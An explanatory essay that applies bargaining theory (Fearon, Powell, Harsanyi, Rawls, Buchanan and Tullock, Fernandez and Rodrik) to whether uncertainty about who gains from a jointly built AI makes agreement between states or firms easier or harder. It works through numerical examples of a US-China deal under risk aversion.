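# Does not knowing whom a shared AI will empower make agreement easier or harder?

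## Why might parties who would all gain from building one AI together fail to agree?

A shared AI is a system that several parties build or own together, so they have to agree on its objectives. The parties might be states, companies or the two owners of a household robot. They could all do better by pooling their work, because separate projects tend to race, which is expensive and leaves less time to make the systems safe. Whether they could agree on terms is a question for bargaining theory, the branch of economics and political science that studies how people divide gains they can only get together, and why they sometimes forgo them. The parties to a shared AI may also have to settle terms before any of them knows whom the finished system will strengthen most. According to an old argument in political philosophy, this ignorance helps, because people can't tilt the rules toward a position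 they can't foresee. Scholars of war have reasons to be less sure, which start with the question of why rational parties ever fail to agree.

### Two principals and one machine

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together or obtain one each. The nations are the shared system's principals, the parties whose aims it should serve. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they fall back on separate systems. This no-deal outcome may mean an arms race between the two states. Critch adds that the harder the negotiations are, the more likely both nations are to give up and build alone.

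In the simplest case, the principals bargain over two weights, w₁ and w₂. The machine maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utility functions, which give numerical scores for how well each outcome serves them. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the machine will lower principal 2's score by two points to raise principal 1's by one. Fixed weights are enough while the principals hold the same beliefs about the world, but Critch shows that such weights stop being efficient once those beliefs differ.

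A jointly owned AI can favour one side through its objectives. But giving the principals' interests equal weight would not make their gains equal, because they also differ in what they can do with the output, and no agreement on weights can change that. Suppose the AI designs a better factory and both principals receive the plans. The principal with more engineers, more capital and a government able to push the change through will gain more from them. The political scientist James Fearon similarly suggests in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the largest military effects may go to whichever state works out how to use the technology to transform its defence industry. He thinks this probably depends more on society and government than on the AI.

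Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows what the terms of an agreement might look like. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal, which its author expects to be wrong in many specifics, ties votes to equity and gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about the system's basic objectives need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The founding members' leaders would also hold kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would keep a part of the encrypted model. These two safeguards are included because the United States might take over the data centres after the AGI exists, which no voting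 rule could prevent.

### What the parties may know

"Uncertainty about who will gain" can describe at least three quite different situations, and most of the argument turns on keeping them apart.

Under shared ignorance, no party knows who will gain, all assign the same odds, and each knows that the others do, as when two governments both put the chances at fifty-fifty and know this about each other. A party has private information when it knows something about its own strength or resolve that the others do not, and it may misreport what it knows. For example, a company may know that its laboratory is a year ahead, or that it would quit a race early. In open disagreement, the parties have heard each other's estimates and still hold different ones. Critch's model allows for open disagreement, since his principals can hold different beliefs, know that they differ, and see no reason to change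 them.

Fully rational parties may be unable to disagree openly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, discusses the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. Robert Aumann showed that such agents cannot "agree to disagree" if they started from the same assumptions, because they cannot know both that they are rational and that their estimates differ. On this view, a gap between two estimates means that one party knows something the other does not, or that someone's reasoning is flawed, whether through national pride or because the world is complicated and some analysts handle it better than others. Real governments can certainly disagree because of flawed reasoning, and Fearon excludes it only from a strict theory of rational conflict.

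A risk-averse party prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, for instance $50 in hand to a coin toss for $100. Parties also discount the future, valuing a benefit next year at only a fraction δ of the same benefit now. Patient parties have a δ close to 1. One unit every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) units today, or ten units if δ is 0.9.

### Why costly conflict is a puzzle

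Fearon writes about war, but most of his reasoning applies to any dispute where failing to agree leads to a gamble and some loss for both sides. An AI race fits that description.

Most historians who called a war rational meant that some leader expected to gain more than they would lose by fighting. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why the two sides failed to settle. Fighting destroys value, so both would have done better to accept the war's eventual settlement at the start. An explanation therefore has to identify what kept them from an agreement that both preferred to fighting. The appeal of war is not enough to explain this, nor is the lack of a world government to forbid it.

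In the model behind this, states A and B dispute something of total size 1, and A's share is x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. If both are indifferent to risk, war is worth p − c_A to A, so A will accept any x above that. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B will accept any x below p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width, c_A + c_B, equals their combined loss from fighting.

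In Fearon's example, two sides can split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives it an even chance of winning the full $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable splits. If each side's satisfaction grew only with the square root of its money, a free coin toss for $100 would be worth no more to it than a certain $25, so there would be room for a deal even if fighting cost nothing. Neither side knows who would win, but both agree on the odds, and the uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal.

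One possible explanation is that some things cannot be divided, such as a throne or perhaps control of a single AI. Fearon doubts that this explains much, because parties can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done over construction contracts. Critch builds a lottery into the AI, which draws a random number before it first acts and then follows one policy permanently. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but a destructive one, so both sides would prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds. However, a peaceful lottery works only if the loser honours the result. The problem is therefore one of keeping promises, as it is in Fearon's second explanation of war.

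### Hidden strength and the reasons to bluff

Fearon argues that a lack of information does not by itself explain why parties fail to agree when a bargaining range exists. They could ask each other for what they don't know, and they have strong reason to do so because a misjudgement may lead to war. An explanation must therefore also show why they can't resolve their uncertainty by communicating.

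Suppose A and B are again dividing $100, with even odds if they fight and a cost of $20 to A, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A does not know whether fighting would cost B $5 or $40, and thinks the two equally likely. B will yield up to $55 if its cost is low and up to $90 if its cost is high. If A demands $55, it gets $55 for certain. If A demands $90, it has an even chance of getting $90 or a war worth $30 to it, which averages $60. A risk-neutral A therefore demands $90 and accepts an even chance of a war that both would rather have avoided. Fearon proves more generally that if A's own costs are low enough, its best demand carries some risk of war. This can happen even though the two sides agree on the odds of winning, because they lack common knowledge of B's cost of fighting.

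Letting B speak first does not help. A soft B gains $35 if A takes it for a tough one, so both kinds of B will claim to be tough and A learns nothing from the claim. A signal is informative only if it carries a burden or risk that a softer party would not accept. Mobilising troops can meet that condition, but largely because it creates a real danger of war. Fearon concludes that even such signals will not generally remove the risk of war and may add to it.

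Hidden capability works in much the same way, and his main case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought that they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff told the council which chose war that the odds were even, provided that Japan attacked at once. The two estimates of victory add up to something near 1.5, when they ought to add up to 1. A little arithmetic shows how much damage such a gap can do. If A expects to win with probability p and B with probability r, A wants at least p − c_A and B wants at least r − c_B, and both demands fit into the whole only while p + r is no more than 1 + c_A + c_B. With the costs of the $100 example the limit is 1.4. (Whether this mutual optimism, as political scientists call it, explains many wars is in dispute.)

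Japan had good reason for its estimate. Its intelligence service was far better than Russia's, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army, which few European observers had noticed. Japan offered compromises repeatedly through 1903, but the Tsar's government gave little ground because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Russians might have conceded more if Japan had told them the truth about its strength. But they had no reason to believe such a claim, and to make it credible Japan would have had to reveal how it planned to win, which would have spoiled the plan.

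An AI developer with a hidden lead would face the same choice. Proving the lead might get it better terms in a joint project, but might also show rivals how to catch up. Verification is also harder than it was with missiles, because code is easy to hide or disclose selectively.

Fearon himself sees a limit to this explanation. If private knowledge of military strength often caused wars, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought and become less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders revise their views of an opponent's resolve all the time. He suspects that limits on leaders' reasoning may explain more of their disagreement about relative strength than private knowledge does.

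### Promises that nobody can rely on

Fearon's second explanation, the commitment problem, does not depend on anyone keeping secrets. A deal that all parties would prefer fails because some party will have reason to break it later and nobody can stop that party from doing so. The case that matters most for a shared AI is preventive war, where one side attacks now because its rival is growing stronger.

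Fearon models this by letting the bargaining repeat forever. In each period t, the benefits total 1. A demands a share x_t, and B either accepts or goes to war. A would win a war with probability p_t, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. B suffers a one-time loss of c_B if there is a war, measured in units of one period's total benefits. Both sides discount future benefits by a factor of δ per period. A's chance of winning starts at p₁, rises to p₂ in the second period and stays there. Both sides know all of this.

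Start with what B can get by attacking at once. It wins the whole stream with probability 1 − p₁ and pays its cost, so war is worth

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B.

Next, what happens if B waits? From the second period on, A is strong and demands as much as B will bear. That is the share which makes B indifferent between peace and war under the new odds:

x₂ = p₂ + c_B(1 − δ).

A would like to prevent an attack in the first period, and the most it can do is to take nothing and leave B everything. B then gets 1 now, and afterwards, discounted, whatever A's later demands leave over:

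1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ).

B attacks if war is worth more than this best possible peace. Putting in the value of x₂, multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

The left side measures the rise in A's strength, shaded a little by discounting. The right side is B's cost of war, made very small by the squared term when B is patient. (The formula holds while x₂ is no more than 1, since A cannot demand more than everything.)

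Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, war costs each side one period's benefits, and A's chance of winning is 0.3 today. Attacking now is worth 6 to B. If A's chance will rise to only 0.33, the best peace B can get is worth 6.13, so B accepts it. If it will rise to 0.7, A will demand 80 per cent from the second period on, so the best peace is worth 2.8 to B, and B attacks. Both would do better under a permanent split of 65 per cent for B and 35 for A, which would give B 6.5 and A 3.5, while war gives them 6 and 2. But both know that A would abandon this split one period later, when it could take 80 per cent without a fight.

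In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even though it does not fear that A will attack and each side understands the other's motives perfectly. The war comes "despite (and in fact partially because of) the states' agreement about relative power". If B underestimated how strong A was about to become, it would take the early concessions and keep the peace. A cannot talk B out of its forecast, because the forecast is right and A shares it. A published forecast that both sides believed could have the same effect.

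Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising restraint there, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger, so it would have been worth little. Fearon thinks this problem contributed to the war by making German leaders more willing to take a risk, which other misjudgements then turned into a catastrophe.

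In the model, A has one way it might prevent an attack. If A can give away some of the sources of its coming strength, it lowers p₂ and may remove B's reason to attack. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, in this way. The kill switches and the divided model in Forethought's proposal seem to serve the same purpose. They would leave the United States less able to exploit its position once the system works, and so would make its earlier promises easier to believe.

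### How large a shift, and how fast

Powell shows that the preventive-war result is one case of a more general problem. In the general case, parties have a stream of benefits to divide but cannot commit to future divisions, each can use force to secure a share at some cost to the total, and the balance of power shifts over time. He finds the same structure in studies of coups, long civil wars, and how politicians insulate government agencies from their successors.

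The argument needs only a few more symbols. Let V be the value of the whole stream, 1/(1 − δ), and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B could each secure by force at time t. To keep B from fighting now, a rising A must offer it at least M_B(t). A can hand over everything today, which is worth 1. It can also promise future benefits, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves A with less than M_A(t+1), because A could then take that much by force. The most that A can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]. Bargaining fails when this falls short of M_B(t), and rearranging gives

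δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

Even when all parties have complete information, agreement fails if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is the amount the parties save by not fighting.

Powell's condition requires a larger shift in power than Fearon's. With the numbers used above, B attacks in Fearon's game if A's chance of winning is going to rise from 0.30 to about 0.35 or more. Under Powell's condition, peace becomes impossible only if it is going to rise to about 0.55. The thresholds differ because Fearon lets A take the entire surplus once it is strong, while Powell assumes A makes the most generous promise it would have any reason to keep. The danger therefore depends a good deal on how much the stronger side would concede in later talks.

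The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. A large shift spread over many periods need not prevent agreement if each step is smaller than the surplus and the terms can be adjusted along the way. Agreement is also easier when fighting would be more destructive. For very patient parties, Powell's version of the preventive-war condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the chance of winning and d is the fraction of all the benefits that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it destroys half or more, no rise is enough. By this condition, parties who believed that an AI race would destroy most of AI's benefits would have little to fear from a power shift alone.

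Powell finds the same mechanism where striking first brings a large advantage, since a side that keeps talking gives that advantage to the other. He also finds it where the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In Fearon's example, Stalin seems to have wanted a few tiny Finnish islands in 1939 to defend Leningrad, and Finland refused to cede them largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. Such small concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance of power only slightly, but one that shifts it sharply can. A shared AI is also a source of power, because a principal that does well out of the system will have more leverage in the next round of talks about its weights.

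Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could move the balance of power that far and that fast where both sides have nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy some of its rival's cities remains dangerous to invade, however capable the rival's AI, so he expects no sudden leap in classical military advantage. His argument is strongest for national survival and weaker for trade, influence and marginal territory, whereas the 1995 model concerns the terms of peace in general. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to rivals, and set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war. A forum post of the same year, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligent AI,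 finds the risk of war significant, and gives more weight to the commitment problem. All three sources are about war, but a joint project could collapse over a much smaller shift in power, because a party would lose far less by leaving it than by fighting.

### Opposite advice about information

Anyone who blames private information for breakdown will want the parties to know more. Sarah Kreps takes roughly this view in Kreps and colleagues, arguing that uncertainty, more than capability, leads states to miscalculate, that the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives, and that visible progress and shared forecasts would steady relations between rivals. This is correct in the example of the soft and the tough B, where there would be no war if A knew how much B would lose by fighting.

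In the preventive-war model, both sides already know p₁, p₂, the costs and each other's motives, and B still attacks, so more disclosure would not help. Powell thinks that explanations based on hidden information also misread some history. Many civil wars go on for years after the fighters have learned each other's strength and resolve. In the 1930s, Britain made repeated concessions to Hitler while it was deeply unsure of his aims. As it grew more confident about what he wanted, it realized that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Openness can fix a breakdown caused by bluffing. But if the obstacle is that one side will soon be strong enough to break its promise, openness may reveal this to the other side.

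## Does not knowing who will gain make agreement easier?

Advice about disclosure doesn't apply when nobody yet knows who will come out ahead, because the parties have nothing to disclose. Two ideas suggest that this is the best time to settle. The first, from moral and constitutional theory, is that people can't tilt the rules in their own favor if they don't know which rules will favor them. The second is that risk-averse parties have reason to insure each other against losing until they know who has lost, just as householders can buy fire insurance only before a fire. Insurance is the main reason given in recent arguments that rival powers should agree to share the gains from AI while the race is still open.

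### A chooser who might be anyone

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi argued that to judge an economic system impartially, a person should judge it as if in "complete ignorance of what his own position" would be, with an equal chance of being each member. William Vickrey had sketched much the same idea in 1945. Suppose one system gives its three members utilities of 9, 6 and 3, and another gives them 7, 7 and 5. An observer with an equal chance of being each member expects a utility of 6 from the first system and 6⅓ from the second, and so prefers the second. This method ranks systems by average utility. Harsanyi therefore thought he had derived utilitarianism from little more than the ordinary theory of choice under risk.

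Mongin (2001) shows in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Harsanyi's observer knows less in his 1955 paper than in his 1953 paper. In 1953 the observer doesn't know their own income, which is roughly the position of Vickrey's observer. In 1955 they don't know whose tastes they will have either, so they must judge a monk's poverty as the monk would and a banker's as the banker would. Mongin doubts that the argument establishes its conclusion. Not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are equal, and moving from one to the other requires a much disputed principle of Laplace's. If observers may assign their own odds, each ends up with a different weighting of the members' interests, and they no longer agree on which system is best.

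In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1971) assumes even greater ignorance. The parties don't know their class, their talents, their intelligence, their idea of a good life or even their psychological quirks, so that "no one is able to design principles to favor his particular condition". They also choose without using odds. They compare the worst position under each arrangement and pick the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Applied to a society, the rule ranks institutions by how the least advantaged person fares.

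Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought maximin, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, was an absurd way to make any decision. In his example, someone in New York has two offers, a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane. The worst outcome of going is death in a crash, so a follower of maximin must refuse, however safe the plane and however good the job. Weithman continues the dispute over odds in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, arguing against the philosopher Lara Buchak that the ideals behind Rawls's version of the thought experiment rule out the information the parties would need to treat every position as equally likely.

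More importantly for bargaining, though, the choosers in both Harsanyi's and Rawls's theories have nobody to bargain against. Behind a complete veil, they all have the same information and the same interests, so any one of them could decide for the rest. Because this set-up guarantees unanimity, neither Harsanyi nor Rawls has to explain how parties with rival interests would come to terms. Their theories describe what fair terms might look like, but give little reason to expect that two governments, each knowing which government it is, would sign them.

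### People who know who they are

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, start from people who know their own names, incomes and opinions but face a long series of later decisions. These people cannot predict which issues will come up or whether they will be in the winning or losing coalition.

They must choose how many members of a group have to consent before the group can act. Requiring more consent gives each person more protection from decisions that go against them, and unanimity protects them completely. It also makes every decision slower and harder to reach, and the difficulty rises steeply near unanimity because each member can hold out for a bribe. Each chooser looks for the number that minimizes the combined burden of unwanted decisions and of reaching agreement. Since they expect to be sometimes in the majority and sometimes not, they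 all want the rule that works best for an average participant. They may still disagree about how a rule will work in practice, but Buchanan and Tullock expect discussion to narrow such differences, much as it does among players who settle the rules of a game before playing.

They also set out the conditions under which someone would push for a partisan rule. That person would have to foresee the issues, foresee how some of them would turn out under the best general rule, and know of another rule under which those issues would go better. The gain would have to exceed the partisan rule's losses on all the other issues, and everybody else would have to accept the rule. People can often foresee a few issues, but weighing them against all the rest takes near-omniscience, and the need for general consent blocks most of the remaining attempts.

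In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this condition the veil of uncertainty and argued that the veil is thicker when rules are general and long-lasting. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price of milk, but might accept a rule that ended political interference with all prices, because its effect on their own wealth is harder to work out. Brennan and Buchanan also thought that people in this position would try to avoid disasters. Nobody would agree to let a randomly chosen citizen decide who goes to prison, even though everyone has the same chance of being chosen. Econlib's review of the book, *Rules for Non-Radicals*, accepts that this kind of uncertainty enlarges the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether it does so enough for everyone to agree.

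This theory only partly fits a bargain over a shared AI. Buchanan and Tullock's choosers face many decisions, win some and lose others, and so gain from an efficient rule even if they are indifferent to risk. A contest for control of advanced AI might happen only once and have a permanent result, so later wins could not make up for a loss. The terms are not general either. Forethought's plan for an international project, for example, gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so everyone can see whom it favours. Buchanan and Tullock also say that their reasoning fails where one group is already dominant and knows it, because on economic grounds alone such a group would never choose rules that gave the others an equal part.

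Real uncertainty about who will gain is also temporary. Unlike Rawls's parties, who never learn who they are, real parties will find out who gained while the agreement still has years to run, and may then wish they had held out for more. They can also put off signing to see how things develop. Any case for an early deal has to account for parties who know who they are, may already be ahead, and can wait.

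### Two powers and one prize

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of such a case. Two people each have an even chance of getting 100 units of some resource or 25, and when one gets 100, the other gets 25. Each person's satisfaction equals the square root of what they hold. Without an agreement, each expects a satisfaction of 7.5, the same as they would get from a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each is certain to get 62.5 units. The agreement doesn't increase the total, but both are better off because neither bears any risk.

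The main example puts the United States and China in this position on a much larger scale. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. Each side now has 10 units of resources. The winner will have 10,000 and the loser 1. Both sides put the chance that the United States wins at p, and each knows that the other does. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds one point, and going from half of all resources to all of them is worth no more than going from one unit to two.

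Without a deal, the utility the United States can expect is

p · log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) · log₁₀(1) = 4p.

The sure amount r that would be just as good satisfies log₁₀(r) = 4p, which gives r = 10^(4p). China wins with probability 1 − p, so the same steps give 10^(4(1−p)). These are the least that each would accept in place of the gamble. A deal has 10,000 units to divide, and whatever is left after both have had their minimum is the surplus:

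S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

The last column below adds an assumption about the haggling, which is that each side gets its minimum plus half the surplus.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | US share if they halve the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 82% |
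| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 96% |

At even odds, each side would accept a hundredth of the prize instead of racing, so both would prefer almost any division to a race. As the odds move away from even, the favourite's minimum rises much faster than the underdog's falls, so the room for a deal shrinks, though slowly at first. A side with a 90 per cent chance of winning everything would still accept 40 per cent of the prize. An equal split gives each side 5,000 units. The United States prefers this to racing as long as 4p is no more than log₁₀(5,000), which is about 3.70, so the split suits both sides for any p between roughly 8 and 92 per cent.

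Forethought compares this bargain with Harsanyi's veil but grants that the parties are behind only a partial one. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being either power, would choose the equal split at any value of p because it maximises average utility. If the powers themselves halve the surplus, they would choose the equal split only when p is one half. With p at 0.9, they would agree on about 70 and 30. Real uncertainty about who will gain therefore produces the impartial answer only when it is symmetrical, because otherwise the side with better prospects has more bargaining strength.

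### Why waiting costs something, and who may wait anyway

News about the race will change p. Forethought argues that waiting for this news makes the surplus smaller on average, whatever the odds are now, and that the side that is behind would be mistaken to wait in case the odds swing back.

First, if both sides reason well from shared information, they expect tomorrow's forecast, p, to equal today's on average. They may be sure that p will change, but if they expected it to rise or fall on average, they would have adjusted it already. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

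The second step concerns the shape of the surplus. Differentiating S twice gives

S″(p) = −16 (ln 10)² [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p))],

which is negative for every p. The curve is concave, meaning that it bends downward throughout, and a concave curve loses more from a move toward certainty than it gains from an equal move toward even odds. By Jensen's inequality, the average of S over tomorrow's possible forecasts cannot be higher than S at today's forecast.

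For example, suppose p is 0.8, and a large test next year will either raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.5. For 0.8 to be the right estimate today, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall. The surplus is now about 8,400 units. It would be 9,800 after the fall and 3,688 after the rise, which averages to about 5,700 at those odds. When news destroys a chance to insure, economists call it the Hirshleifer effect.

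The leader may still hold out. If the two sides halve the surplus today, the United States gets about 5,790 units and China 4,210. If they wait and halve it after the test, the United States will get about 8,150 or 5,000. With logarithmic utility, it values that gamble as much as a certain 6,930, so it turns down 5,790. China would get 1,850 or 5,000 by waiting, which it values as much as a certain 2,570, so it would much rather sign now for 4,210. The trailing side therefore wants an early deal and the leading side has reason to delay, as long as both treat the rule for splitting the surplus as fixed.

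They need not take it as fixed. Forethought replies that China can offer better terms in return for an early signature, and the example shows that suitable terms exist. The two countries could agree today on the average of their two possible future deals, about 7,100 for the United States and 2,900 for China. Each would then be certain to get what it would otherwise get only on average, which both prefer because they dislike risk. The argument works for any later deals, because the parties can always agree now on the average of those deals.

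It also suggests that the fall in the surplus overstates how much the two sides lose by waiting. The average surplus drops by about 2,700 units in the example. But if they are certain to make a deal after the test, waiting only exposes them to risk about its terms, which is equivalent to losing about 500 units (the 10,000 available, minus the 6,930 and 2,570 that waiting is worth to them). They lose much more only if waiting might mean no deal at all. Forethought thinks that such deals happen "early, or never", since a power that has already won has nothing left to insure. That is true at the very end of the race, but well before then, the urgency depends on how likely later talks are to fail, which the model does not cover.

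### How much rests on disliking risk

Everything so far depends on how strongly the two powers dislike risk. If neither disliked it, and each side's utility equaled its resources, the gamble would be worth 10,000p + (1 − p) to the United States and 10,000(1 − p) + p to China. These add up to 10,001 whatever p is, one more than the deal's total of 10,000, because the model leaves the loser of a race with a unit that the deal does not count. The two sides would then gain nothing from sharing risk at any odds, so they would have no reason to sign before the news rather than after it.

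Risk-neutral powers could still agree in order to avoid the costs of racing, but shared ignorance makes agreement neither easier nor harder for them. If the race would cost each side 500 units, the surplus from agreeing is about 1,000 whether p is 0.5 or 0.9. This surplus is Fearon's bargaining range. A forecast shifts the range toward the favourite without narrowing it, at least until the underdog's minimum reaches zero.

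Between these two cases, the surplus varies widely. With the square-root utility of the pooling example, it is about 4,900 units at even odds, 1,760 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 190 when that chance is 99 per cent. An equal split then suits both sides only if each has between about a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of winning. At the other extreme, two powers that followed Rawls's maximin rule would consider only the single unit left to the loser. Each would accept anything above that, even with a 99 per cent chance of winning. It is hard to imagine a government negotiating this way, and Harsanyi's example of the traveller who will not board the plane shows why.

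Fearon thinks it plausible that leaders dislike gambles in which they could lose a war, since they normally want to keep their territory and power. He compares a leader who likes such gambles to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, though Hitler may have been one. Two powers of that kind might find no deal that both would accept. If utility grew with the square of resources, each would value an even chance of getting all 10,000 units as much as a certain 7,070, so no division could satisfy both. But logarithmic utility implies much more than ordinary caution, since a state holding half of everything would hardly care about the other half. That seems to fit someone who wants to be safe and rich, but it fits poorly with a government that wants to be first, or a movement that wants its values to prevail everywhere and sees each extra star as worth as much as the last.

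The two sides may also differ in how averse they are to risk. Suppose the United States has logarithmic utility, China is indifferent to risk, and the odds are even. China will want at least 5,000 units, and the United States will take anything over 100. Many deals would satisfy both, but all of them leave the United States with no more than half. The less risk-averse side in effect insures the other against losing and takes a larger share in return. Each side therefore has a reason to seem less afraid of losing than it is, so the incentive to bluff returns even though both know the odds.

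### Other things the surplus depends on

The result depends as much on large stakes as on dislike of risk. If we keep the logarithm but the winner takes 9,000 units and the loser is left with 1,000, each side's minimum at even odds rises from 100 to 3,000, and the surplus drops from 9,800 to 4,000. At p = 0.9, the surplus drops from 6,016 to about 1,530. A world in which advanced AI leaves the loser fairly comfortable is surely better, but it gives the two powers less to insure against.

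Fearon noticed the same effect in war. Military technology sometimes makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate rarer. This can make war less attractive to both sides if they care most about survival, which can widen the bargaining range and may help to keep the peace. Many scholars instead expect such technology to cause wars, because it seems to favour attackers. Fearon separates the effect of more variable outcomes from that of an advantage to striking first, which narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep.

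The model also assumes that the two powers agree on their odds of winning, but a deal can still be possible when they don't. If each put its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, each would still accept 3,981 units, and there would be enough for both. Risk-neutral powers with the same beliefs would demand 9,000 each, which is more than there is to share. Strong risk aversion can therefore allow a deal despite a lot of mutual optimism, but it is uncertain how risk-averse real governments are.

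### Why a forecast alone does not end the talks

In the logarithmic model, a deal remains possible until the result is almost certain. At p = 0.99, the United States wants at least 91 per cent of the total, China would accept about 0.01 per cent, and 879 units remain to be shared. Forethought says that some deal exists at any odds short of certainty, though the one unit left to the loser lowers the limit to about 99.999 per cent. A more confident forecast leaves less to share and tilts the deal toward the favourite, but it cannot by itself explain why talks would collapse well before the result is certain.

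The available terms may be too coarse for the parties to agree. Buyers and sellers can settle on 91 per cent or 93, but an institution may offer only a few arrangements, such as equal votes or none. If an equal split is the only one on offer, the talks fail if a forecast exceeds 92 per cent, even though an unequal split would still have suited both sides.

A narrow range of deals is also easier to miss. Fearon suggests that private information and bluffing may do more harm when the set of enforceable deals is small. When p is 0.5, the United States can misjudge what China will accept by thousands of units and still make an offer that China prefers to racing, but when p is 0.99, its margin for error is less than 900 units. So forecasts could contribute to a breakdown without being enough to cause it on their own.

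Yet a wide range of possible agreements also leaves more to fight over. At even odds, any split from 1 to 99 per cent is better than racing, and the model gives no reason to choose one over another. Symmetry makes an equal split the obvious choice for two powers, but it may not be enough to settle the matter among many parties who must all consent. Buchanan and Tullock expected that under unanimity each member would try to capture the whole benefit of agreement, that stubborn members would be rewarded, and that the time and effort spent bargaining in a large group might have no limit. Behind a complete veil, however, nobody would have a reason to be stubborn.

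The largest assumption is that the parties will keep to the terms. The commitment problem arises again here, because a winner that honours an equal split gives up 5,000 units it could have kept. Forethought is unsure whether AI-based monitoring and enforcement could hold the winner to the deal, but is more hopeful than not. A commenter on Forethought's shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful and thought it dangerous to assume that the stronger party would honour such a deal.

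## When does uncertainty about the gains prevent agreement?

In Forethought's model, each power decides for itself and the two can agree on any division of the prize. But coalitions, legislatures and cabinets often decide by vote, usually on one proposal at a time. People who don't know whether they will gain can then defeat a proposal that most of them would have welcomed in hindsight.

### A reform that sixty people would have wanted

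Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how this can happen even if nobody minds risk. Suppose 100 people vote by simple majority on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain 1 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 1 and forty will lose 1, but none of the sixty knows which group they are in. If they all knew, sixty people would vote for the reform and it would pass. As it is, each of the sixty expects

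(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3,

so all sixty vote against it and it fails. The group forgoes a total gain of 20. Everyone may know all this, including that a majority would end up better off, and the reform will still fail.

The sixty voters are as uncertain as the two powers in the insurance argument, but risk aversion makes the voters more reluctant to agree and the powers keener. The powers face a gamble unless they sign a deal that fixes their shares, whereas the voters face one only if they pass the reform. An agreement on a shared AI could resemble either case. If it fixes what each party receives, it is insurance. If it only sets up a joint system whose benefits will go to whoever can best use them, some parties may see it as a gamble.

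Ignorance can also help a reform to pass. In a second example, ten people are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067. None of the ninety knows which group they are in, so each expects to gain about 0.015, and all 100 vote for a reform that will hurt seventy of them. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that uncertainty still favours the status quo over time, because mistaken rejections last longer than mistaken reforms. Once a reform is in force, the losers find out who they are and can repeal it, whereas a group that rejects a reform learns nothing and will reject it again. Some voters will also oppose a reform from the start because they expect it to be repealed and don't want to adapt to something temporary.

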